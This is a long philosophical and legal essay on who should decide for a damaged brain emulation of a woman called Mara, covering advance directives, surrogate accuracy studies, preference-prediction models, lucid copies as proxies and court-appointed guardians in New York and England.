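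These figures are weak evidence about Mara's case. Respondents had to imagine an emulation "done optimally", which hers was not. Those with no interest in biostasis for themselves could answer as they thought someone who had signed up for it would, so some answers may be guesses about other people's views. McKenzie and colleagues also acknowledge that they found respondents through a biostasis conference and their own professional networks. They cite a survey of philosophers about a teletransporter, an imaginary machine that destroys your body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. In that survey, 40.1% considered this death and 35.2% considered it survival.

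Asking the emulation whether it is Mara would not help much either, because it would repeat the donor's opinion. As one respondent remarked, a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about emulation would be enthusiastic too. A sceptic's emulation would be unhappy to learn that it was running on a computer, unless the sceptic had accepted the idea beforehand.

### Control without identity

Buchanan and Brock argued that a directive can stand even if its author no longer exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they accept that nobody may take over the affairs of another person. But they use "person" to mean a being with certain mental capacities, which they think dementia can destroy. If it does, they say, the earlier self has "something like a property right" over what remains, presumably much as people control what happens to their corpses.

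Mara might claim the same right over an emulation too damaged to count as a person. But unlike a corpse, the emulation can be frightened in the evenings, and the encyclopedia calls extending such a right to a conscious being controversial. The word "property" is especially worrying for an emulation because the laboratory may already regard the software as its own.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan also gives priority to the earlier person's interests, even though he thinks severe dementia leaves the earlier and later selves with little reason for special concern about each other. He reasons partly that a severely demented patient has no strong interest in staying alive. A proxy could not simply assume that an emulation lacks this interest if it is content on some days.

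### Whether Mara foresaw this

Dworkin limits precedent autonomy to people who made an earlier decision about the circumstances they are now in. It isn't enough that refusing treatment would have suited their character. Most people with dementia never made such a decision, so the right does not cover them. Mara signed something, but she may not have imagined an emulation with a few seconds of memory that still knows her husband's voice.

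Read literally, Mara's phrase "if I am no longer myself" applies when the emulation is not Mara, and in that case she had no authority over it. Wrigley likewise argues that, on the psychological account, the loss that brings a directive into use can also cancel it. But Mara probably meant a change in her own character and memory, as people do when they say that a confused grandfather is no longer himself. The instruction might then apply, but the proxy must decide how much change she had in mind.

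Wrigley also sets out an argument from ignorance that goes back to Buchanan. A decision about treatment is valid only if the patient has enough information, and she can't foresee every condition she might develop or every treatment doctors might invent, so a decision made years ahead may not be valid. Wrigley thinks the argument has limited force, because some directives cover treatments that the patient understood well and that haven't changed since. A woman who has nursed her mother through dementia, for example, knows a good deal about what she is refusing. Mara had no such experience, because nobody has ever lived as a damaged emulation or cared for one.

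A donor could be more specific than Mara was. She could say whether "stop" means a pause or deletion, which losses should trigger it and how long they must last, whether the laboratory should attempt repairs first, and what should happen if the emulation seems happy. Wrigley warns that a very specific directive may not fit what happens, while a very general one is hard to apply. He notes that people increasingly appoint a proxy, either instead of a directive or alongside one. That seems sensible for a donor who cannot foresee much. It would not solve the identity problem, because if the emulation is a different person from Mara, she could not choose a proxy for it.

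### Margo and the contented emulation

Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom Dworkin discusses in his 1993 book *Life's Dominion*, is a common example in arguments about advance directives. She enjoys her life. If, while she could still decide for herself, she had written a directive refusing life-prolonging treatment, it would be hard to say whether her carers should follow it now.

Dworkin says a person's earlier wishes should still bind after she develops dementia. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying music or avoiding pain, from critical interests in having one's life go according to one's values. A critical interest can outlast a person's awareness of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that it makes sense to preserve a dead sailor's beautiful boat for his sake, although he will never know. Dworkin thinks that Margo, who has dementia,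 still has an interest in avoiding what she saw as its indignity, and that this remains her most important interest even though it now means nothing to her.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser argues that a proxy must decide for the patient as she is now. A decision made today can affect Margo's present and future but not her past. It may be sad that her earlier wishes go unfulfilled, but letting her die would not repair that and would take away a life she enjoys. Dresser also doubts that a patient whose psychology has changed drastically is the same person who signed the directive.

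Mara's daughter, who wants to stop the emulation, could appeal to Dworkin, and her husband could appeal to Dresser. If the emulation were frightened all the time, both views would support stopping it, because that would follow Mara's instruction and spare the emulation distress. The views conflict only to the extent that the emulation is content. A proxy following Dresser would want a reliable record of its good and bad days.

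Dworkin's argument is harder to apply to Mara than to Margo. Unlike Dresser's, it depends entirely on the emulation being Mara. Mara's critical interests were also divided. In the usual telling, Margo wanted to avoid a bad end to her life, but Mara agreed to the scan, presumably because she hoped for more life. A proxy who considers only her instruction to stop may overlook how much she was willing to risk to continue.

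On the other hand, one reply to Dworkin is weaker for emulations. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues in the encyclopedia that a period of senility can do only limited damage to the story of an otherwise successful life, so a demented patient's interest in surviving should usually outweigh that damage. This argument depends on the period being short. An emulation that doesn't age might run for longer than the 61 years Mara lived. If the emulation is Mara, the period she had asked others to prevent would then make up most of her life.

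Jaworska has another argument that fits Mara's emulation better. She describes patients in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease whose short-term memory is so poor that they are constantly confused, but who still care about their families or believe in helping others. They can no longer work out how to live by these values. Dworkin would give authority to their earlier selves, but Jaworska thinks the values they still hold should prevail and a proxy should help them act on those values. If the emulation asks after Mara's husband, calms down when he speaks and objects when he leaves, it may value his company even though it cannot remember his last visit. Seana Shiffrin, another critic of Dworkin, thinks the ability to make choices and control one's own experience is enough to deserve protection, so an emulation's repeated request for a quieter room would count for something whether or not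 it expressed a deeper value.

### The laboratory's contract

Suppose Mara also signed a contract promising the laboratory five years of experiments on her emulation. Her instruction was meant to protect her control over her own life, but the contract gives control to the laboratory, which might argue that the emulation has inherited her obligation.

Rothblatt comes closest to arguing for that in *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. She argues that a person who asks for a mindclone has already given all the consent the mindclone needs, because the two are the same person. She compares this to someone who agrees to 22 plastic surgeries and comes out looking like somebody else. But the surgery patient can call off the eighth operation after seeing the result of the seventh. Whether or not the emulation is Mara, her consent does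 not let the laboratory hold it to five years of experiments, because Mara should have the same right to withdraw as any research volunteer, and anyone else never agreed to take part.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that closely related digital minds might share rights and responsibilities, just as the law holds people responsible for what they did when they were younger. Their examples are intellectual property and reputation. A copy might reasonably inherit a share of a debt or a patent, but an obligation to let researchers experiment on its mind is far more personal. They also write that a digital mind capable of informed consent should not have to work without giving it, and warn that consent is a poor safeguard when somebody has engineered it. An emulation that cannot consent at all would seem to need more protection than one that can.

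It is also doubtful that Mara could have given informed consent to the experiments. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) insist on informed consent from donors but admit that nobody could tell them all the risks. They suggest a training period, partly to help volunteers come to terms with the decision and to let those who will drop out do so early. They assume that the donor survives the scan, and worry that she might regret it but find that ethical rules forbid her to turn the emulation off. If a living donor could lose control of her emulation, it is hard to see why a dead donor's signature should let a laboratory keep control.

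The contract can still show that Mara allowed the laboratory to scan her brain, and it may settle who pays for the hardware. It is also evidence that she valued research, which a proxy might take into account. Rothblatt herself describes an alternative for minds that cannot consent to their own creation, in which a review board or guardian consents for them. That board or guardian must consider the patient's interests and must not care mainly about the experiment's success. Rothblatt expects that "some tortured minds may be created inadvertently" and says that developers should promptly put them into a sleep mode. A contract that forbade sleep mode for five years would conflict with her proposal.

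### If the emulation is someone new

If the emulation is a new person who has never been able to make decisions, Mara's instruction does not bind its proxy. The proxy cannot use substituted judgment either, because there is no earlier, capable version of this person whose choice the proxy could reconstruct. The emulation resembles a patient who has never had capacity, and under the usual order of standards, a proxy for such a patient can decide only by the patient's best interests.

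Mara's values still matter. Jaworska points out that people who have never had capacity can still care about particular things, such as painting, dancing or a relative, and that a proxy should try to see a decision from their point of view. Much of what is good for anyone is getting what they care about. The emulation started with whatever the scan preserved of Mara's tastes and attachments, so her values are a reasonable first guess at its own. If she loved choral music and hated being alone, the proxy could play the emulation a choral recording, watch how it reacts, and arrange company in the evenings.

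Dworkin gives the donor's values much the same role even when identity is not in doubt. He allows a proxy to speculate about what a patient would have wanted, but only as evidence of her best interests, because he thinks autonomy protects the decisions people actually made. So if Mara is the emulation but did not foresee its condition, Dworkin and someone who thinks the emulation is a different person could give the proxy nearly the same advice, which is to learn what Mara valued and see how much of it the emulation still seems to value.

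When the emulation's behaviour contradicts the guess, the behaviour should count for more. Mara may have been a private woman who disliked fuss, but if the emulation is calmer with somebody in the room, it should have company. But its preferences are not decisive. Jaworska notes that a person who has never had capacity may want something without realising that it would destroy the other things they care about, and then the proxy should protect those things.

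Mara's opinion about whether her own life was worth prolonging is the least safe of her wishes to apply to the emulation. She may have thought that life without memory would be degrading because she compared it with 61 years of remembering. The emulation cannot make that comparison, and if it is a new person, it has not lost anything it ever had. Deleting it because Mara would have hated to live that way would apply her standard of dignity to another person's life.

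The evidence is also weakest when the proxy most needs it. A lightly damaged emulation probably shares most of the donor's values, but it may be able to speak for itself. Damage severe enough to require a proxy also makes the donor's values a poor guide. Some decisions would be unfamiliar to any donor. Mara probably had no view about how fast the emulation should run, or whether a restart from last week's saved state would be good for it.

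If the emulation shows no sign of caring about anything, and only seems comfortable at some times and distressed at others, the proxy can rely only on the general goods that courts and doctors use for infants and patients with the most severe brain damage. These include freedom from pain, comfort, and the development or recovery of mental abilities. Even these goods may need adapting, because philosophers developed theories of well-being with ordinary, capable humans in mind, and Bostrom and Shulman warn that what is good for a digital mind may be very different from what is good for a human. A proxy for Mara's emulation could start by finding out what makes its fear in the evenings worse.

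## The donor's family, a living donor or another copy as proxy

A proxy for Mara's emulation has to spend enough time with it to learn what frightens it in the evenings, and her husband and daughter are the obvious people to ask. Hospitals also turn to relatives when a patient has not named a proxy. Unlike a hospital, a laboratory might also be able to ask a donor who survived the scan or a second copy of the emulation that works properly.

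### How the law ranks relatives

American statutes call a proxy for medical decisions a surrogate. If the patient appointed nobody and no court-appointed guardian is available, the statute gives authority to a default surrogate. The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023), a model law for states to adopt, lists default surrogates in a fixed order. Delaware enacted its own version in the Delaware Code's *Default surrogate* (2025), and the Utah Legislature's version took effect in January 2026.

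Anyone the patient has identified for the role, even in conversation, comes first on the model list. Her spouse is next, unless the couple are divorcing or legally separated, or the spouse abandoned her more than a year ago. Adult children and parents share third place. A live-in partner follows, then siblings, then grandchildren and grandparents. The last three places go to someone who has routinely helped the patient make decisions over the past six months, a stepchild she raised, and any other adult who has shown her special care and knows her values. If people in the same class disagree, the clinician follows the majority of that class, and people in lower classes have no vote.

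England has no such list. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a spouse or child has no automatic power to decide. Whoever provides the treatment, usually a doctor, decides in the patient's best interests. The doctor or other provider must consult those who care for her or take an interest in her welfare, where that is practicable and appropriate. A relative can decide only if the patient gave him a lasting power of attorney while she had capacity, or if a court has appointed him.

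On the American model, Mara's husband would decide alone, and her daughter, who ranks one class below him, could not outvote him. On the English model, both would have a right to be heard, but the decision would fall to whoever provides the care, which for an emulation is the laboratory. Most doctors have little to gain from how a patient's treatment is decided, but Mara's laboratory has a stake in the decision because it wants more data.

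The Uniform Law Commission considered letting doctors choose a surrogate from among the relatives, as a minority of American states do. It rejected the idea partly because surrogates act as a check on professionals, and a doctor who could pick the surrogate could pick one who agreed with him. The same reasoning counts against letting a laboratory choose between Mara's husband and her daughter.

A default surrogate has a fiduciary duty to put the patient's wishes and interests ahead of his own, and if he can't or won't, the clinician may turn to the next person on the list. Nursing home staff cannot be surrogates for the home's residents unless they are family, which suggests a similar bar on the laboratory's engineers. A default surrogate also cannot make decisions for which a guardian would need a court's specific permission. In some states these include sterilisation, and a legislature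 could add deleting an emulation.

The Act also lets a patient who lacks capacity rule somebody out as her decision-maker by clearly communicating, in words or gestures, that she doesn't want that person deciding for her. Mara's emulation might manage this even though it cannot follow a question about repairs. Becoming agitated when the daughter speaks would probably not be clear enough, because the emulation might be upset by what she said or by a fault in its hearing.

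### Whether kinship carries over

The scan killed Mara, so her husband is a widower. If the law treated the emulation as a new person, a list of proxies that begins with the spouse would not include him, and the daughter would not count as its child. If the law treated it as Mara, he might still be married to it. It would be strange for his authority to depend on which theory of identity a court preferred, since the emulation recognises his voice either way.

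The last place on the American list avoids this difficulty, because it depends on care and familiarity instead of marriage or descent. Mara's husband qualifies if he visits, notices what calms the emulation and knows what it seems to value, but a sister who hasn't seen Mara for twenty years doesn't. But somebody has to judge who cares enough, and a fixed list exists partly to keep professionals from making that judgement.

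It would be better for the donor to name a proxy before the scan. Default lists of proxies exist because many people never plan for incapacity, but a brain scan of this kind is always planned, and the laboratory could refuse to start until the donor had signed a nomination. Even if the emulation turned out to be a different person from the donor, the nomination would be a sensible starting point, much as parents name in their wills the person they would like to raise their children.

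### How well relatives know the patient's wishes

The usual case for letting relatives decide is that they know what the patient would want, that they care about her, and that she would have chosen them. Researchers have tested the first claim most thoroughly. They describe an illness to a patient, ask which treatments she would want, and separately ask her surrogate to predict her answer. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine for months, and doctors think she is unlikely to wake. The patient and surrogate are each asked whether doctors should try to revive her if her heart stops.

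In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), David Shalowitz and colleagues pooled 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates correctly predicted the patients' treatment preferences about 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing on a yes-or-no question. Surrogates chosen by the patient did no better than those the law would have assigned, and discussing the patient's preferences beforehand did not improve accuracy. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler warn in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) that surrogates may do worse still in real emergencies, when they are frightened and grieving.

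Later reviews have found similar accuracy. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports agreement ranging from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. It also cites some evidence that preparation helps. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, discussing preferences beforehand was associated with a 29% increase in accuracy, and in a 1997 study surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about her values. But the more recent *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, concluded from the wider literature that planning doesn't easily improve accuracy. Discussions seem mainly to make surrogates less likely to admit that they don't know.

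An average also doesn't show which choices surrogates get wrong. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* tested 200 pairs of patients and surrogates and found 76.5% agreement overall. When the options were a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment, nearly all patients wanted the drug, and surrogates predicted that choice 96% of the time. But when the options were the drug or a standard clinical trial, 43 patients wanted the trial, and only nine of their surrogates predicted it. Across the scenarios, agreement was barely better than chance after adjusting for how common each answer was. Surrogates seem to do well when the patient wants what most people want.

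Relatives who guess a donor's wishes by asking what a reasonable person would choose may go badly wrong, because most people don't want their brain cut into sections in the hope of running on a computer. Mara's husband knows that she agreed to the scan, but he may not know whether she did so out of curiosity, fear of death or a wish not to leave him. Each motive would suggest a different attitude to the damaged emulation.

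Relatives' own attitudes also affect their predictions. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that surrogates believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. Some errors may come from differences in how much risk the two partners would accept. A cautious daughter might therefore assume that her mother, Mara, would refuse an experimental repair that Mara would have accepted.

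No proxy could be right every time, because patients change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care unpredictably. Some disagreement between patients and surrogates may reflect these changes, so 68% agreement is better than it looks. It is still a weak basis for deleting an emulation on the ground that Mara would have wanted that.

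### Affection, grief and money

Surrogates who are bad at predicting a patient's choices may still care for her well. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mostly white, educated American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on her preferences. Under the standard of substituted judgment, they should have focused on her preferences. But if an emulation is a new person rather than the donor, it would need a proxy who focuses on its well-being, as these surrogates did for their patients.

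Affection can also distort a relative's judgment. MDedge's *Surrogates' Emotions Influence Decisions Made for Critically Ill* reports that Zier and colleagues found surrogates for intensive care patients to be systematically optimistic about the patients' prospects. According to the report, such optimism can lead to treatment that serves the surrogate and does not reflect the patient's values. In a hospital, the patient's decline usually corrects this optimism eventually, but an emulation might not decline. If Mara's husband keeps believing that a repair is a year away, the laboratory can keep the emulation running for decades because of that belief.

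Grief could lead her daughter to want the emulation stopped, because hearing her mother's voice ask the same question every few seconds might be unbearable. Each relative could sincerely mistake their own need for the emulation's. One check would be to ask the husband whether he would still keep it running if he could never visit again, and the daughter whether she would still stop it if she never had to hear it. Neither could be sure of the answer, but hesitation could suggest that their own need was influencing their choice. Comparing what they say with the record of the emulation's good and bad days would also help.

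Acting as a surrogate harms some of the people who do it. Wendler and Rid (2011), in *Systematic Review*, examined how making treatment decisions affects surrogates, using 40 studies covering 2,854 surrogates. At least a third suffered emotionally, most commonly from stress, guilt and doubt about whether they had chosen correctly, according to Relias Media's *Making health decisions for others not easy on surrogate*. These effects often lasted months and sometimes years, according to *1 in 3 surrogate decision-makers carries lasting emotional burden* (2011). Knowing which choice fitted the patient's preferences most often eased the burden. Nine of the studies also found benefits, such as satisfaction at having helped.

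Mara's family could not expect that relief, because nobody can tell them with confidence what she would have preferred. They might also have to keep making the decision. A hospital surrogate who agrees to withdraw a ventilator may feel guilty afterwards but won't be asked again, whereas a husband who pauses an emulation can restart it at any time for the rest of his life. A proxy for an emulation should be free to resign, and the laboratory would need to know in advance who takes over.

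Money creates a more ordinary conflict. Suppose Mara left her savings in a trust that pays for the emulation's hardware, and her daughter inherits whatever remains when the emulation stops. Every month it runs reduces her daughter's inheritance. Heirs often decide for dying patients, and the Uniform Law Commission's Act does not disqualify them, presumably because few close relatives would be left if it did. But a dying patient's care lasts a limited time, whereas an emulation could use up the whole trust. Mara could have avoided this conflict by leaving the remainder to a charity with no say in what happens to the emulation.

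If Mara's husband has collected life insurance for her death, he has a reason to deny that the emulation is Mara, since the insurer might want its money back if she had survived. Yet he may want to keep the emulation running because he thinks it is his wife. He could end up making contradictory claims to the insurer and the laboratory about whether she died. Anyone appointing him as proxy should ask what payments he has claimed and from whom.

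### Relatives who deny that it is her

Mara's daughter might believe that her mother died in the scan, but this should not disqualify her as the emulation's proxy. She could still think that the emulation feels fear and deserves company. She might then be a better proxy than her father, because she would watch how it behaves instead of expecting it to behave like Mara.

But if the daughter believed that the emulation was a recording with nobody there, she could hardly weigh its interests, since she would think it had none. The American rule that a clinician may pass over a surrogate who is unable or unwilling to carry out her duties would seem to apply. If the laboratory enforced that rule, however, it could declare any inconvenient relative unfit, so somebody independent should hear the objection. The daughter might also be right, so her view should still count in the argument about whether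 the emulation is conscious, even if she does not decide what happens to it.

### Whether Mara would have chosen her family

The remaining reason for trusting relatives is that patients want them. Citing earlier research, the Uniform Law Commission notes that most Americans who appoint a surrogate choose a close relative, most often a spouse, followed by a child. A review of people with heart failure, *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients*, also found that patients often choose spouses or adult children, and that more than half of the patients studied preferred a surrogate to decide. This preference was particularly strong in Asian populations, while Western patients leaned towards deciding for themselves or sharing decisions.

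Some people want a proxy who is less close to them instead. *Knowledge, attitudes, and preferences of healthy young adults regarding advance care planning* draws on focus groups at a university in Pittsburgh. One student did not want her parents to decide for her because they adored her and their judgement "would be clouded". She asked for someone more objective.

A patient who chooses her husband may also care more about sparing him a fight with doctors, or letting him say goodbye properly, than about how well he predicts her wishes. Those are good reasons to choose him for a final illness, but weaker reasons to give him control of an emulation for thirty years. Mara may never have considered that role when she thought about who should speak for her in hospital. Asking her before the scan would have been easy, and her answer would be much better evidence than other people's usual preferences.

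### Predicting what Mara would have said

A computer might predict a patient's wishes better than her relatives do. Shalowitz and colleagues tested this in 2007 with a single rule that was based on opinion polls and used no information about the individual patient. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance that she would afterwards be able to reason, remember and communicate, and that she would refuse it otherwise. The rule matched patients' answers in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates matched them in 78.4% on the same scenarios, which were easier than average.

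Mara's emulation cannot remember, so under this rule the decision depends on whether its chance of repair is at least 1%. Nobody could show that the chance is lower, because a paused emulation can wait indefinitely for better engineering. The rule would therefore favour keeping almost any damaged emulation in some form. But the people polled were thinking about recovering in a hospital, and may have felt differently about waiting two centuries in storage.

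Annette Rid and David Wendler made a fuller proposal in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that their patient preference predictor would use large surveys to link people's treatment preferences with characteristics such as age, education and religion, then use an incapacitated patient's characteristics to estimate what she would choose. Critics objected that we can learn little about what a particular woman of 61 wanted, or why, from knowing what most women her age want.

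Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* that a personalised version would answer that objection. They propose further training a language model on one person's material, which might include emails, medical records, and answers to questionnaires about hypothetical treatments. They call the result a "digital psychological twin", though it would not be an emulation. It would predict which treatment the patient would want, how strongly, and how she would like the decision made, for instance whether her family's views should override her own.

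*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) was the first test of a machine-learning predictor. Starke and colleagues used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third used richer details about each person's preferences. The researchers repeatedly trained the models on four-fifths of the data and tested them on the rest. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners, and the best accuracy was 70.6%. The test covered only one question, and most participants were not facing the decision, but studies usually test human surrogates the same way.

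None of these models was the language-model twin that Earp and colleagues had proposed. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that they had not finished testing a detailed prototype by April 2026. Results from other fields are promising but mixed. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes digital twins built from more than 500 survey answers per person, which predicted further answers with 71.7% accuracy. That was about 88% of the rate at which people reproduced their own earlier answers (about 82%). In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), language models given 20 examples of a person's decisions about allocating kidneys barely improved at predicting that person's other decisions, although a small neural network trained on the same examples reached 82% accuracy in one version of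 the test.

Nobody can check such a prediction against the wishes of a patient who never regains capacity, and even a patient who recovers may have changed. Earp and colleagues accept this but reply that relatives' predictions have the same problem. They also discuss Starke and Jox's worry that a personalised model might default to the most common view in its original training data. This would be especially misleading for an emulation, because much of what people have written about life as an upload is fiction, and the model could present ideas from a novel in Mara's phrasing.

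Detailed instructions written before the scan would improve the model's training data. The laboratory should not train the model alone, since whoever selects the data can influence the prediction.

Relatives would probably accept a predictor as an adviser. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, and 21 of them supported using one. The other five said they would not use one, because they based decisions on the patient's best interests. Many thought surrogates should determine how decisions are made, and some feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny expensive care. Mara's daughter could reasonably fear the opposite, that the laboratory would use a prediction to justify years of experiments. The safest use of a predictor is probably to test confident claims. If the husband is certain that Mara would have wanted to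 go on and a model trained on her letters predicts otherwise, somebody should ask him what evidence he has.

### If Mara had survived

Suppose a later scanning method leaves the donor, Mara, alive, and doctors then cure her illness. She goes home, and a few weeks later the laboratory tells her that it is running a frightened, forgetful emulation of her that knows her husband's voice.

A living donor would know what she had wanted better than any relative or predictor could. She could explain what she meant by "no longer myself", whether "stop" meant a pause or deletion, and which losses she had feared. She might also recognise things in the emulation that engineers would miss, such as a tune it hums when anxious.

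But her position has changed since she signed the instruction. She was then deciding what should happen to a mind she expected to be her own, and stopping it would have meant giving up her hope of survival. Now she can say that she would rather die than exist like that, have the emulation deleted, and carry on living.

She might also have strong reasons to want it gone. The emulation has her memories but may have lost her discretion, and it could tell an engineer about an affair or repeat what she really thinks of her sister. She may be paying for its hardware. Her husband may be spending three evenings a week with it because it calms down when he arrives. A court would hesitate to let anyone with these interests decide whether a patient lives.

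Medicine has no exact equivalent of Mara's relationship to the emulation. A parent is perhaps the closest comparison, because she brought the emulation into existence and knows it intimately. Bostrom and Shulman argue that whoever creates a digital mind is morally obliged to consider its welfare, if it has moral status. They also suggest that digital minds may need something like child protection services, because anyone could mistreat them unseen inside a private computer. On this view, Mara has duties towards the emulation because she made it, and making it does not entitle her to destroy it.

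She could still be a good proxy for decisions in which she has nothing at stake, such as what music to play or which memories to bring up when the emulation is distressed. It would be safer to treat her as a witness on whether the emulation should continue. Her evidence would be most convincing when it went against her own interests. If she found the emulation humiliating and expensive and still argued for keeping it, that would be a strong reason to believe she saw something worth keeping. Her opinion that it would be better off deleted would need support from its behaviour.

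### A second copy that works

In another version of the story, Mara still dies in the scan, but the laboratory traces the memory fault to an error in its software, corrects it and starts a second emulation from the same scan. The new copy can follow a conversation, and two assessors find that it has capacity. The first emulation is still running, and it is confused and often afraid.

The lucid copy seems very well suited to substituted judgment. It remembers signing the instruction and what Mara was thinking when she did. Unlike Mara, it also knows what it is like to wake up as software, while her family can only imagine whether that is lonely, boring or a relief.

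The lucid copy doesn't know what the damaged emulation's existence is like. It has never lost a question halfway through answering it, so it may be as horrified by the prospect as Mara would have been, and as likely to misjudge it. The two also begin to diverge as soon as the second one starts. After a year of work, visits and new friends, the lucid copy would be more like a sister who had grown up in the same house. The laboratory could avoid this by starting a fresh copy from the scan for each decision, but each would be another mind, created to answer a question and then perhaps paused. Bostrom and Shulman think that minds able to evaluate their own creation should be treated so that they are likely to approve of it, and a copy created for a single decision might well not approve.

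The two emulations may also need the same money. If Mara's trust can pay for one emulation for twenty years or two for ten, the lucid copy would gain ten years if the other were deleted. It might not notice this motive, since it could sincerely believe it was ending the suffering of a damaged version of itself. As with the daughter, reserving separate funds in the trust for each emulation would remove most of this conflict.

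Selection by the laboratory would be harder to detect. A laboratory could start the scan twenty times with slightly different settings, interview every copy about research, and put forward the most enthusiastic one as proxy. That copy would pass an honest capacity test and give its sincere opinion. Bostrom and Shulman describe a similar danger in the labour market, where an unusually compliant mind might be copied many times because employers want compliance. A nursing home couldn't select a proxy this way because patients don't have twenty nearly identical relatives.

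The donor could prevent some of this by stating before the scan whether any copy may speak for another, and how the laboratory must choose that copy. For example, the role might go to the first copy that passes the capacity assessment. The laboratory would then have to keep a record of every copy it started, including those it paused after a few minutes, and let an outsider inspect it. Otherwise nobody could tell whether the chosen copy was really the first to pass.

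Majority voting, which the American model law uses when relatives of equal rank disagree, would be a serious mistake with copies. If two copies favoured deletion and one opposed it, a laboratory that wanted to keep its subject could start three more that were likely to oppose it. Agreement among copies would also add little evidence, because copies of one scan have the same gaps. If the scan missed whatever made Mara dread being dependent, none of the copies would be troubled by dependence. It would be better to treat all the copies as one witness.

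The lucid copy could still be a very useful witness. An assessor might ask it, without telling it what anyone else had said, how it would want to be treated if its own memory failed, and then compare its answer with the husband's and daughter's predictions. If the copy had time to consider the question and nothing to gain from how it answered, its answer would probably be better evidence of Mara's values than her relatives' guesses or a model trained on her emails.

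Making another copy the proxy is riskier than appointing a relative such as a husband, because the copy also runs on the laboratory's computers, and the laboratory might pause it for refusing an experiment. Before it took on any authority, the copy would need guaranteed running time that did not depend on its decisions, and someone outside the laboratory who could enforce that guarantee.

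## Guardians appointed by a court

Unlike Mara's husband, her daughter or a working copy of her emulation, a court could make the laboratory obey. When a patient has no suitable relative, or her relatives cannot agree, a judge may appoint a guardian, whom the court then supervises and can dismiss. That would be an obvious step for a family as divided as Mara's, but courts appoint guardians for persons, and the law may well regard her emulation as the laboratory's property.

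### How New York appoints a guardian

New York judges can appoint a guardian for an incapacitated adult under Article 81 of the state's Mental Hygiene Law, *Proceedings For Appointment of a Guardian For Personal Needs or Property Management* (2014). A relative, the head of a care facility or anyone else concerned with the person's welfare may start a case by filing a petition. The law's *Petition* section requires the petitioner to explain why the proposed guardian is suitable, list any other resources considered, such as an existing power of attorney, and give an opinion on whether those resources would be enough.

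The judge then signs an order that opens the case. The *Notice* section requires the hearing within 28 days of the signing, unless there is good cause to postpone it. The order must also name a court evaluator, an investigator who interviews the person and reports back. Under the *Hearing* section (2021), no judge may decide that a guardian is necessary without a hearing. The parties can bring lawyers, call witnesses and cross-examine them. The hearing takes place in the person's presence, at the courthouse or wherever the person is, so a judge hearing Mara's case might have to visit the laboratory.

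Under New York Mental Hygiene Law's *Power to appoint a guardian of the person and/or property*, a court can appoint a guardian without the person's agreement only if clear and convincing evidence shows that she is likely to suffer harm. The harm must be likely because she cannot look after her personal needs or property and cannot adequately understand that inability and its consequences. The judge looks mainly at what she can and cannot do. A guardian must also be necessary, so the court might not appoint one if others already meet the person's needs reliably.

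If the petition succeeds, the court gives the guardian only the powers the person's needs require, in the least restrictive form. By analogy, a judge might let a guardian for Mara's emulation inspect its logs and arrange its visitors, but not approve changes to its memory.

New York has a second guardianship statute for people with developmental disabilities. Albany Law School's *Guardianship for Adults with Developmental Disabilities in New York* (2020) describes the two statutes as starkly different in perspective and procedure. The second statute relies more on diagnosis. That would make it a poor model for emulations, because diagnosing a scanning fault doesn't show which decisions an emulation can make.

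A guardian must file a first report within 90 days of appointment and then one every year. Court examiners read the reports to check that the guardian has obeyed the court's order and looked after the person or her property satisfactorily, according to the New York Appellate Division, Third Department's *Mental Hygiene Law Article 81 Examiners*. If a report is missing, the examiner must send the guardian a demand to file it within 15 days, according to the New York State Senate's text of the statute. If he still doesn't file, the examiner can ask the court to act. The judge may remove a guardian for disobeying an order, for misconduct or for any other just cause, and may end the guardianship if the person recovers.

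### The Court of Protection

In England and Wales, the Court of Protection hears cases about people who may be unable to decide for themselves, under the Mental Capacity Act. Most applicants need the court's permission to bring a case about someone's health or welfare. The applicant files a professional's assessment of the person's capacity and must notify the person and, usually, several relatives or others close to them. The judge decides on the balance of probabilities whether the person has capacity, which is an easier standard for the applicant to meet than New York's.

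If she lacks capacity, the judge can make the decision himself, in her best interests. Under the Act, this is preferable to appointing a deputy, the nearest English equivalent of a guardian. If the court appoints a deputy, it must keep his powers as narrow and brief as practicable. The Office of the Public Guardian, which is part of the government, supervises deputies and collects their reports. The court can dismiss a deputy who exceeds his powers or acts against the person's best interests.

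A single ruling would suit a decision such as whether to attempt a particular memory repair. But judges are too slow to make everyday decisions about how fast an emulation runs, who visits it and whether to restart it after a crash. An emulation would probably need someone with continuing authority over such matters, with the gravest decisions going back to the court. Both systems already reserve some of these for the court, since neither gives a guardian or deputy unlimited authority over life support.

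### What a guardian adds

A relative who becomes proxy under a default list has legal authority but little power to enforce it, because the laboratory controls the computers. If the laboratory refused to say how often it had restarted Mara's emulation, her husband could do little except complain. A guardian could ask the court that appointed him to order the laboratory to hand over the records, and the laboratory would risk contempt of court if it refused.

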